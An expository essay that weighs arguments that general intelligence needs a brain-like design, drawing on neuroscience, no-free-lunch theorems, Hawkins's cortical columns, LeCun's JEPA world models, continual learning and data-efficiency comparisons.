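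In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged the result for neighbours too. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. They also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction could itself have removed the trend in overall geometry, and they regard convergence at that level as an open question.

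*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that larger models will match brain recordings better. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights are large enough to predict brain responses to language. Current models are far larger and more capable, so much of their added ability may have come without a closer match to the brain.

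Even a close match would be ambiguous, because language models learn from text that people wrote. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* describes this text as a filtered projection of brain activity, so models could inherit human-like representations from their data. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like reasoning, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

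Even if the Platonic hypothesis is right, it also gives little support to the claim that general intelligence needs a brain-like architecture. The hypothesis is about representations, which are mostly learned. If networks with many different designs develop brain-like representations once they are capable enough, then every general system may have such representations, but engineers don't need to copy the brain to get them.

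### Predicting a brain and working like one

Some researchers now train large networks on brain recordings. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained on recordings from mice watching action films. It predicts how the neurons would respond to new images. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans of people watching films, listening to podcasts and reading. Naveen writes in *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* that TRIBE v2 draws on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people.

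The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about what "foundation models" of the brain will explain. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* argues that larger models, more computing power and recordings from many species could uncover the principles of brain function. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives some reason for optimism, since different animals doing the same task show similar collective patterns of activity, so a model can apply what it learns from one animal to another. It also warns that the models may be too complex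 to understand and that they have no body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body's mechanics can simplify the control that neurons must provide. If so, researchers who model only the brain could mistakenly attribute some of the limbs' work to neurons.

A model can predict brain activity without resembling a brain. TRIBE v2, for example, feeds the output of existing video, audio and language networks into a transformer, which means little of its design is based on the cortex. It produces only predictions of brain scans, so it could predict the scan of someone planning a journey without being able to plan one.

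A model can also predict brain activity accurately by using the wrong procedure. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva describes a language model that predicted activity in the auditory cortex despite being trained only on text. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so the model could predict responses to sounds by tracking the number of letters. When Toneva's team disrupted the model's representation of word length, the prediction failed at once. This kind of intervention is better evidence than a brain score because it identifies what the prediction depends on.

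The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses planetary orbits to make a similar point in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted future positions very accurately. When they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, it gave different laws of gravitation for different subsets of the data. Zador expects a transformer could likewise predict the firing of neurons in the motor cortex without revealing what the circuit computes.

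Knowing a brain's layout doesn't settle how it works. Neuroscientists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the 1980s, but Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people still argue about what the wiring does and why. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Such diagrams show which cells connect, but they don't fully specify how strongly each connection acts, how chemicals that spread beyond individual connections change the cells' behaviour, or what the body and surroundings contribute. Anyone simulating the animal has to measure these separately or estimate them.

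The same is true of artificial networks. A diagram of a transformer without its weights would not show whether the model had learned English or chess. A perfect map of a brain's connections would therefore be only part of what whole-brain emulation needs.

### A version that can be tested

The necessity claim is worth testing only if it rules out some machine that engineers might otherwise build and names a feature that people can check for without first deciding whether the machine is intelligent. The version about functions rules out very little, because human-level general intelligence means matching people's abilities. The version about representations relies on scores that researchers still can't interpret with confidence. Material is easy to check, but requiring living tissue would exclude every machine made of anything else, including those running brain-inspired software, so it doesn't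 help anyone choose between designs. Spikes are also easy to check, but even Clay and colleagues, who model their software on the cortex, see no need to simulate them.

The learning rule and the layout are more promising. Combining them gives a version of the claim in which no machine will reach human-level general intelligence unless it consists of specialised areas linked by feedback and keeps changing its own connections as it works, using signals available at each connection.

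"Feedback" and "learning" need to be defined before the claim is tested. A language model already receives its own earlier output as input, and its harness can store notes, so if a transformer succeeded, a defender of the claim could call the loop "feedback" and the notes "learning". Feedback therefore has to mean connections from later to earlier parts of the network itself, and learning has to mean lasting changes to the weights. On those definitions, the claim would be false if a standard transformer with fixed weights could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, including work nobody had prepared it for. The failures of present transformers can't prove the claim, because some other design without feedback or learning might succeed. But the claim would gain support if machines without these features stopped improving while otherwise similar machines with them continued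 to improve.

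## Arguments that only a brain-like design can be general

No machine has yet indisputably matched people across the whole range of intellectual work, so nobody can refute the claim that general intelligence needs a brain-like design by pointing to one. Supporters of the claim still need a reason to rule out untried designs. They usually argue from the human brain being the only known example of general intelligence, from the assumptions that every learner needs, or from an undiscovered learning algorithm in the cortex.

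### The only known example

1. The human brain is the only thing known to have human-level general intelligence.
2. If every known case of an ability has some feature, the ability requires that feature.
3. Therefore, human-level general intelligence requires the features of the human brain.

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because it would make a blood supply a requirement too. A supporter could restrict the premise to features that matter for intelligence, but would then need a way to identify them. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that researchers work from "a sample of one" and proposes counting a feature as a requirement only if any system without it would fail across some substantial class of domains. This is the right test, but applying it to a design that nobody has built means guessing whether the design would fail, which is what the argument was supposed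 to establish.

Differences between people give us a little evidence about which features of the brain and body general intelligence needs. Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. Control of the limbs therefore isn't essential to intelligence, though the body may contribute in other ways. A handful of adults could reason and talk despite having almost no cerebellum. But nobody lives without neural spikes, feedback or changing connections, so we can't learn from human variation whether those are necessary.

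The single example also does not make the necessity claim much more probable. Whether only one kind of design could be generally intelligent or a hundred kinds could, the first creature clever enough to ask the question would have a design that works and would call it brain-like, so we would observe the same thing in either case.

The brain's example does support using the brain to guide the search for general AI. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, call the brain proof that a workable set of learning assumptions exists, and they study it to find those assumptions sooner. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. Both inferences are reasonable, but transformers are also neural networks, so the second doesn't imply that AGI needs a more brain-like design.

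Flight shows how premise 2 can mislead. In the nineteenth century, every animal known to fly under its own power flapped its wings. Birds, bats and insects had evolved flight separately, so an engineer who concluded that powered flight requires flapping would have had three independent examples instead of one. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Animals flap because of the limits of the bodies they evolved, in which muscles can only pull and relax and no limb spins like a propeller.

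The comparison with flight has limits, though. Aeroplanes and birds both stay up by pushing air downwards, so flight did require something that birds do, even though it didn't require flapping. General intelligence may likewise depend on a principle that brains use and transformers don't. The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let us identify which parts of the brain are essential to it. Aeroplanes also lack some of birds' abilities, such as perching on a twig, and a defender of the necessity claim could argue that generality is like one of those missing abilities.

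### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers have a more general reason to doubt premise 2, which is that different materials or mechanisms can perform the same function. They call this multiple realisability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical with one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably be in pain and its brain is very unlike ours. The octopus and the human share a state with the same role, which injury causes and which makes the animal pull away. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the point to the sciences in general. Economic laws apply to money, but money can be coins, cheques or strings of shells, and physics has no single term that covers them all.

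This counts strongly against any requirement for living tissue, but less against a requirement for the brain's layout or learning rule, since a chip could run both. Lawrence Shapiro made a related objection in 2000. He counts two corkscrews as different realisations of the function only if they pull corks in different ways, as a waiter's corkscrew and one with two winged levers do. Making the same corkscrew in aluminium instead of steel doesn't produce a second realisation. By that standard, a generally intelligent transformer would be a second way of being intelligent, but a brain emulation on silicon would not. Putnam and Fodor's arguments for multiple realisability don't show that a second way exists, and they leave open the possibility that only one mechanism can do what the brain does.

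Bakshi uses Fodor's idea to argue instead that the requirements for general intelligence belong to separate levels, including computation, evolution, law and economics, and that progress on one level does not carry over to the others. If that is right, no architecture, even a brain-like one, is sufficient by itself.

### Crows and octopuses

Evolution has produced other flexible problem-solvers whose brains are laid out differently from ours. Crows and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and in a 2018 experiment some, without training, joined short pieces into a stick long enough to reach food. Crows have no six-layered neocortex, and most of their forebrain cells sit in dense clusters. A raven has over a billion neurons in the region that corresponds to our cortex, about as many as some monkeys have. This is a problem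 for the view of George and colleagues, who attribute the arrival of general intelligence to the neocortex.

Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably worm-like. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about two thirds of them in its arms. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and some carry coconut shells across the seabed to use later as shelters.

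Crows and octopuses are good evidence that flexible problem-solving doesn't need a neocortex. They don't show that human-level generality can do without one, because neither animal comes close to the human range. The layouts of bird and mammal brains may also differ less than they appear to. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls form a regular grid, somewhat like the wiring of mammalian cortex. If birds evolved such a circuit independently, it is probably useful, and perhaps hard to do without.

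Crows, octopuses and people also all have neurons that spike, send signals back to earlier stages and change their connections throughout life. Comparing them therefore doesn't count against the claim that general intelligence requires feedback and lasting changes to connections. It doesn't prove that claim either, since birds, bats and insects all flap their wings to fly, yet aeroplanes fly without flapping.

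### The assumptions a learner needs

George and colleagues base their case for studying the brain on the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved in the 1990s. To reach the necessity claim, the argument has to run like this:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other.
2. So a learner that does well on the problems people can handle must start with assumptions that suit those problems.
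3. The brain starts with such assumptions.
4. No other assumptions would do.
5. Therefore, a machine that learns as generally as people do needs the brain's assumptions.

George and colleagues defend the first three premises but not the fourth.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Take three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled yes or no. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees that A is yes and B is no, and has to guess C. Two of the eight labellings fit what it has seen, one with C as yes and the other with C as no. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other, so every learner averages 50 percent. The same is true for every other pair of labels on A and B. If there are n inputs and the learner has seen m of them, 2^(n−m) labellings remain, and exactly half of them give any particular unseen input the label yes.

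The average treats all eight labellings as equally likely. That is like tossing a separate coin for each label, in which case A and B carry no information about C and there is nothing to learn. Suppose instead that the inputs lie in a row, that A is equally likely to be yes or no, and that each later label matches the one before it 90 percent of the time. Yes-yes-yes now has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and yes-no-yes only 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The choice of learner suddenly matters:

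| Guess for C | Average score if all labellings are equally likely | Average score if neighbours match 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same as B | 50% | 90% |
| Opposite of B | 50% | 10% |
| Always yes | 50% | 50% |

Real problems are much more like those in the right-hand column. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and the laws of physics don't change from day to day. But almost all possible problems have no useful pattern. A thousand inputs have 2^1000 possible yes/no labellings, but there are fewer than 2^900 descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2^100 has a description that short. People can't learn problems without a pattern either, and averaged over all possible problems, a human brain does no better than a program that always outputs "yes".

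So premise 2 holds, since a learner does need some assumptions, but the theorem doesn't support premise 4. One broad assumption, such as the preference for simple explanations in Legg and Hutter's formula, might work in many domains. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues showed that even language models with random weights assign higher probability to simple sequences than to complex ones, so a transformer has some bias towards simplicity before training.

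George and colleagues' own method makes premise 4 harder to defend. They trust a feature of the brain only if it also matches a regularity in the world and makes learning or inference more efficient. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges have sideways connections to one another, which suits a world where contours tend to continue smoothly. George and colleagues built similar connections into their vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network. But if assuming smooth contours works because real contours are smooth, an engineer could arrive at that assumption by studying photographs, and a learner could pick it up from enough examples.

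In 2020 Google researchers compared transformers for vision with older networks whose built-in assumptions about images came partly from the visual cortex. The transformers did worse than the older networks after training on about a million images and better after 300 million. Training data had replaced some of the built-in assumptions, but the transformers needed much more of it.

Researchers also disagree about what the brain's assumptions are. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that evolution supplied its learning algorithm and large-scale wiring but no ready-made skills. He thinks Hawkins and George probably agree with him, and that psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum probably disagree, because they think evolution also built in specialised knowledge. An engineer who wanted to copy the brain's assumptions would therefore not know whether to build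 in such knowledge.

### An undiscovered algorithm in the cortex

1. Human general intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that runs throughout the cortex.
2. Nobody has discovered this algorithm, and present AI systems don't use it.
3. No other algorithm can produce human-level general intelligence.
4. Therefore, no machine will have human-level general intelligence until someone discovers the cortex's algorithm and builds it in.

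Byrnes has developed the first two premises in the most detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and is of little use at birth, and a steering subsystem. The latter, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger and pain. He infers that the cortex uses a common algorithm because similar tissue handles vision, speech and planning, and because six-layered cortex changes gradually into older, three-layered cortex. One algorithm with different settings could vary that smoothly, but unrelated algorithms probably couldn't. Humans later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, unmodified.

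Byrnes argues that language models lack the algorithm. He thinks they are far from being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people. He says that billions of them, given thousands of years but no language in their training data, could not invent language as humans did.

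Nobody has run that experiment. Training also no longer consists only of imitation, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that no person has written down. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both trained partly in this way, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Solving these problems is a different task from running a company, but the contest sets new ones every year, so the models could not simply have copied the answers.

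Premise 3 has much less support. Byrnes has not published a full argument that language models must fail, let alone that every other alternative to the cortex must.

Premise 2 may also exaggerate how much is missing. Brains and present AI systems both seem to learn by predicting what comes next. According to an article in The Transmitter, the basal ganglia also learn sequences such as a tennis serve with the same algorithm that taught AlphaGo long sequences of moves in Go. Byrnes agrees that AI researchers already know these methods, but thinks the cortex does something more. If it does, the cortex's algorithm may combine many modest improvements rather than depend on a single discovery, because evolution works through small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear. Engineers could then add these improvements to language models one at a time, and the distinction between brain-like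 and other designs would become less clear. Still, one of the improvements could matter far more than the rest.

Byrnes guesses that brain-like superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away, but admits that it could arrive earlier or later than that. Astral Codex Ten uses a rule of thumb that an approach that has lasted *a* years has a *t* / (*a* + *t*) chance of being replaced within the next *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent.

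### Hawkins and the cortical column

Jeff Hawkins, creator of the Palm Pilot and founder of the research company Numenta, states the necessity claim more bluntly. *We’ll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (Heaven, 2021) reports that he claims to have figured out how intelligence works. OSnews quotes him as saying that engineers needn't emulate the whole brain, but must understand it and "emulate the important parts".

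Hawkins considers the cortical column the important part. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes each column as a small learning system of its own. A column builds a model of a whole object by moving a sensor over it and recording what it senses at each place, in coordinates fixed to the object. Columns that sense different parts can then vote on what the object is. According to the theory, people represent everything this way, from cups to mathematics.

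The program Monty tests the idea on 77 simulated household objects. Monty senses only a small patch at a time. It keeps a score for each possible combination of object, position and orientation, which it updates after every movement. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it moves to where the mug's handle should be. It identified 98.6 percent of objects in orientations it had learned and 93.0 percent in new ones. With new orientations, noisy sensors and every object coloured the same blue, it still identified 73.1 percent.

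Those are impressive scores for a system that learned each object from only 14 orientations, and they suggest that Hawkins's principles are useful. But recognising household objects is one task, and the claim about general intelligence depends on the principles extending to mathematics, which Monty hasn't been used to test. Leadholm and colleagues also acknowledge that roboticists had already treated object recognition as a problem of working out where one is, as a robot does when it navigates a building. This suggests that copying the cortex isn't the only way to reach the idea.

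### What a network can represent and what training can find

Premise 3, that no other algorithm will do, would be easier to defend if transformers could not represent what the cortex does. Some networks do have limits of this kind. A simple perceptron with two inputs outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and the perceptron should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. That requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but also b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no amount of training can produce weights that satisfy both.

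A layer of units between input and output removes this limit. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989, says that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any error ε > 0, there is a network N with one such layer for which

|f(x) − N(x)| < ε

for every x in that range. With a single input, it is easy to see why. Two units can make a bump that is high over a short stretch and almost flat elsewhere, and enough bumps of the right heights will trace any curve.

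Turing completeness is the equivalent property for procedures. A Turing-complete system can run any program, given unlimited time and memory. Transformers that write down intermediate steps and read them back have this property under idealised assumptions about memory and numerical precision. If a computer can run the cortex's algorithm, such a transformer could in principle run it too.

But neither result guarantees that training will find the right weights. In the example with three labels, a network that outputs yes for C and one that outputs no can both fit A and B perfectly. Universal approximation covers both networks, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce the correct one. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will be a practical size. Similarly, an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone has to write the program first. A defender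 of premise 3 can accept both theorems and still predict that training will never lead a transformer to general intelligence, a prediction that only experiments can test.

### Energy use

Some people look for the brain's algorithm mainly because they want its efficiency. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* quotes a pitch from the company Flourish, which promised a system with the learning efficiency and power budget of a human brain. Overmann (2026) says in *Creating Intelligence* that the brain uses about 20 watts, while the clusters that run large language models use megawatts.

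These figures cover very different amounts of work. A 20-megawatt cluster draws as much power as a million brains, but it may be serving a huge number of people at once. Learning is just as hard to compare. Over 30 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours, which the cluster would use in 16 minutes. But every person has to learn from the beginning, whereas developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. A fair comparison would measure the energy used per completed task, including a share of the training energy.

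Even if the brain won that comparison easily, this would show only that it needs less energy, not that other designs can't be general. An airliner uses far more energy than a goose, but both fly. Energy could still become a practical barrier if a machine needed more electricity than anyone could supply or afford. Better chips might remove that barrier without changing the network's architecture, because ordinary chips use much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Overmann, who proposes hardware that computes inside its memory, treats biological plausibility as an engineering strategy and accepts that future machine intelligence may diverge from biology. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system will need only one gaming chip, developers may well abandon transformers to save money, even if transformers could have become generally intelligent.

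## Functions that current models are said to lack

Many researchers who see no need to copy the cortex still think a general machine must do some things that brains do and language models can't. They most often name predicting how the world will change, learning throughout life, learning from little data, and sharing information among specialised parts. This is a weaker claim than saying general intelligence needs a brain-like architecture, because it doesn't specify how the machine must do these things. A missing function supports the stronger claim only if a brain-like mechanism is the only way to provide it.

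### World models

A baby of about one can tell that a ball that has rolled behind a couch still exists, because the baby has begun to build a world model just by watching (Fortune, 2026). According to the news site Transformer, the human world model is in networks spread across the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Recordings from rats suggest how such a model could help with planning. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus normally fire only when the rat is in a particular place. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the cells for places ahead of it fired in sequence, first along one branch and then along the other.

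A language model has no separate component for modelling how things change. It learns whatever it knows about this by predicting text, and its answers alone don't reveal whether that knowledge is a coherent model or a huge collection of associations. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the board position from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match. So a network trained only to predict the next symbol can acquire a world model.

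A model can also predict well without a coherent world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on planetary orbits, trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1 percent of the real streets cut its accuracy to 67 percent. These were small models with narrow training, so we can't infer from them how coherent the world models of today's largest systems are.

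The evidence of a gap is better for predicting physical events. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could anticipate what a cook in a video would do one second later. The score was how often the right answer was among a model's top five guesses, calculated for each action and then averaged. A system with 8 billion weights, built on a language model, scored 27.6 percent. A video model with 300 million weights scored 32.7 percent, and a larger version scored 39.7 percent. Learning from video helped, but even the best system missed most of the time, and the comparison didn't include the strongest language models of 2025.

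Yann LeCun thinks the gap is fundamental. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument, made at a Paris conference in July 2026, that even the largest chatbot learns less about the world from everything written online than a child learns by looking around. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022.

### Predicting representations instead of words or pixels

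A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 pieces of text, so it can give each one a probability. If the next word is equally likely to be "left" or "right", it gives each 50 percent. A video model can't list every possible next frame, because even at 256 by 256 pixels in pure black and white, there are 2^65,536 possible images.

A model could instead predict each pixel's value and try to minimise the squared error. But suppose a leaf is equally likely to flutter left or right, and a pixel will be 1 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right. The best prediction is then 0.5, a grey that will never occur. Modern video generators avoid this blur by producing one possible future at a time, but they still have to fill in details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every blade of grass.

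JEPA predicts an internal description of the scene. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues built at Meta, learns in five steps:

1. A program hides patches of a video clip y, leaving a visible part x.
2. A network called the encoder, E, turns x into lists of numbers, its representation.
3. A second network, the predictor P, takes that representation and the positions m of the hidden patches, and predicts the representation of each hidden patch.
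4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers.
5. Training adjusts E and P to reduce |P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)| over the hidden patches.

Because the encoder is learning too, it can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. In the leaf example, the error can fall to zero if the representation records the tree and leaves out the fluttering. But the encoder could also leave out everything, by producing the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the numbers would carry no information about the clips. The slowly changing copy helps to prevent this, because training never directly adjusts the correct answers to make them easier to predict.

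Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. To make a second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The predictor estimates how the encoder's representation of the scene will change if the arm makes a given movement. Given a picture of the goal, the system tests hundreds of possible movements in the predictor and narrows its search to those whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation. The arm makes one movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

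The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an existing robot model that imitates recorded actions.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
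| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each movement. Cosmos, a video generator adapted to the same job, needed four minutes and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC's results are good for so little robot data, but people did some of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages and fixed in advance when the robot would move on to the next one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

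Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten choices at each step, there are 10^8 possible eight-step plans. A planner could instead choose two moves of four steps each, divide the first into two moves of two steps, and divide the first of those into two single steps. With ten options for every move, it would compare 100 plans at each of three levels, or 300 in all.

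In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues built a system on this principle. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below and has its own, more abstract representation. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 percent of the time with one level and 73 percent with three. Both the stages and the separate representations mattered. A version that divided plans into stages but used a single representation succeeded little more than half as often as the full system, and one that scored undivided plans in the most abstract representation succeeded only 22 percent of the time. But the three-level system did poorly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training recordings were too short to provide enough data. Another weakness is that a bad subgoal at the top misdirects every level below (*WARP-JEPA*, 2026).

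Zhang and colleagues compare their levels to the cortex, where activity changes more slowly in higher areas. But the encoder and the predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, trained in the usual way by adjusting their weights to reduce error. If LeCun is right about what language models lack, the remedy may be to train much the same network to predict something different.

LeCun left Meta to pursue this programme at a new company, AMI Labs. Investors put in $1.03 billion, valuing the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product in three months. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, remember, plan and stay under control. In September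 2026 the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* that co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and that it had announced no products or timetable. So the evidence for its approach consists of research papers, and the maze results come from simulation.

Other companies mean something different by a world model. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, 3D scenes and up to a minute of video, the kind of detailed output that LeCun wants to avoid. The company says that Atlas keeps improving with more training computation, as the scaling view predicts. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a compromise from a university in Abu Dhabi. PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation, as JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction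 against what happens.

### Continual learning

A network that learns something new often loses what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their network had learned to add one to other numbers, but it lost that skill while learning to add two.

A network with two weights can show the cause. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because the second input is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the error. The network now does B perfectly, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, and training finds them if it alternates between A and B.

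The brain may protect old memories by a similar kind of mixing. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so can fit them among older memories. McNaughton and Matthew Wilson had already found that hippocampal cells that fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and the rats did worse at learning where to find food in a maze.

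Everyone agrees that the standard language model lacks this function, since its weights stay fixed while people use it, but they disagree about how far engineers can work around the gap. The simplest method is to put everything relevant into the model's input, which is called its context. Some models accept around a million tokens (the pieces of text they read, each about three quarters of an English word), but the information disappears when the session ends. The harness can also save notes to files and give them back to the model later. When the history of a task gets too long for the context, the harness can replace it with a summary, which is called compaction.

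Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences or the layout of a program. In some ways they are better than human memory, because they don't fade and any number of copies of the model can read them. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A person who kept perfect notes on learning the violin but lost the skill every night would have to start again each morning. Compaction is also limited because whoever writes the summary has to guess which details will matter later.

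Changing a model's weights should be a better way to teach it skills, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on questions it could already answer. When they trained all the weights in the usual way, its score on the old questions fell by 89 percent. When they changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

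In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used one copy of a model to train another. The first copy has a worked example in its input. The second attempts the task without it, and training moves its answers towards those the first would give. Because the second copy is trained on its own answers, its weights need to change less. One model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published another approach, which updates some of a model's weights while it processes a long document. Their model processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a comparable transformer, but was worse at retrieving a specific detail.

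These experiments cover a handful of skills or a single document, whereas an employee goes on learning for decades. But they suggest that lasting learning doesn't require the brain's learning rule, because they all use the same kind of error calculation as ordinary training. Unlike the hippocampus, developers can keep the original training data and mix any of it back in whenever they train a new version. Doing so is expensive for a large model, and it isn't possible when a customer's data has to stay private.

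### Learning from little data

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

The ratio is similar for driving. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more miles in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real-world total is more than 130,000 times as large.

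These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. Waymo's total includes miles that its cars drove after they were competent, and the company needs data on accidents so rare that most drivers never see one. The learner had already spent some 16 years judging distances and guessing what pedestrians will do. A language model also learns far more than a child does, including dozens of languages and most of the sciences. The winner of the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, was a modified transformer that did better on tests of grammar than some models trained on vastly more text. A transformer can therefore learn a lot of grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. Factual knowledge takes more text, since a model can't learn facts that its training data doesn't contain.

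LeCun replies that words are the wrong thing to count. He has often estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. This gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes at roughly four bytes per token. By this count, the child and the model have received similar amounts of data, so the child's apparent efficiency largely disappears. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and the volume of visual data can't be what makes people generally intelligent, because children who are blind from birth grow up generally intelligent without any.

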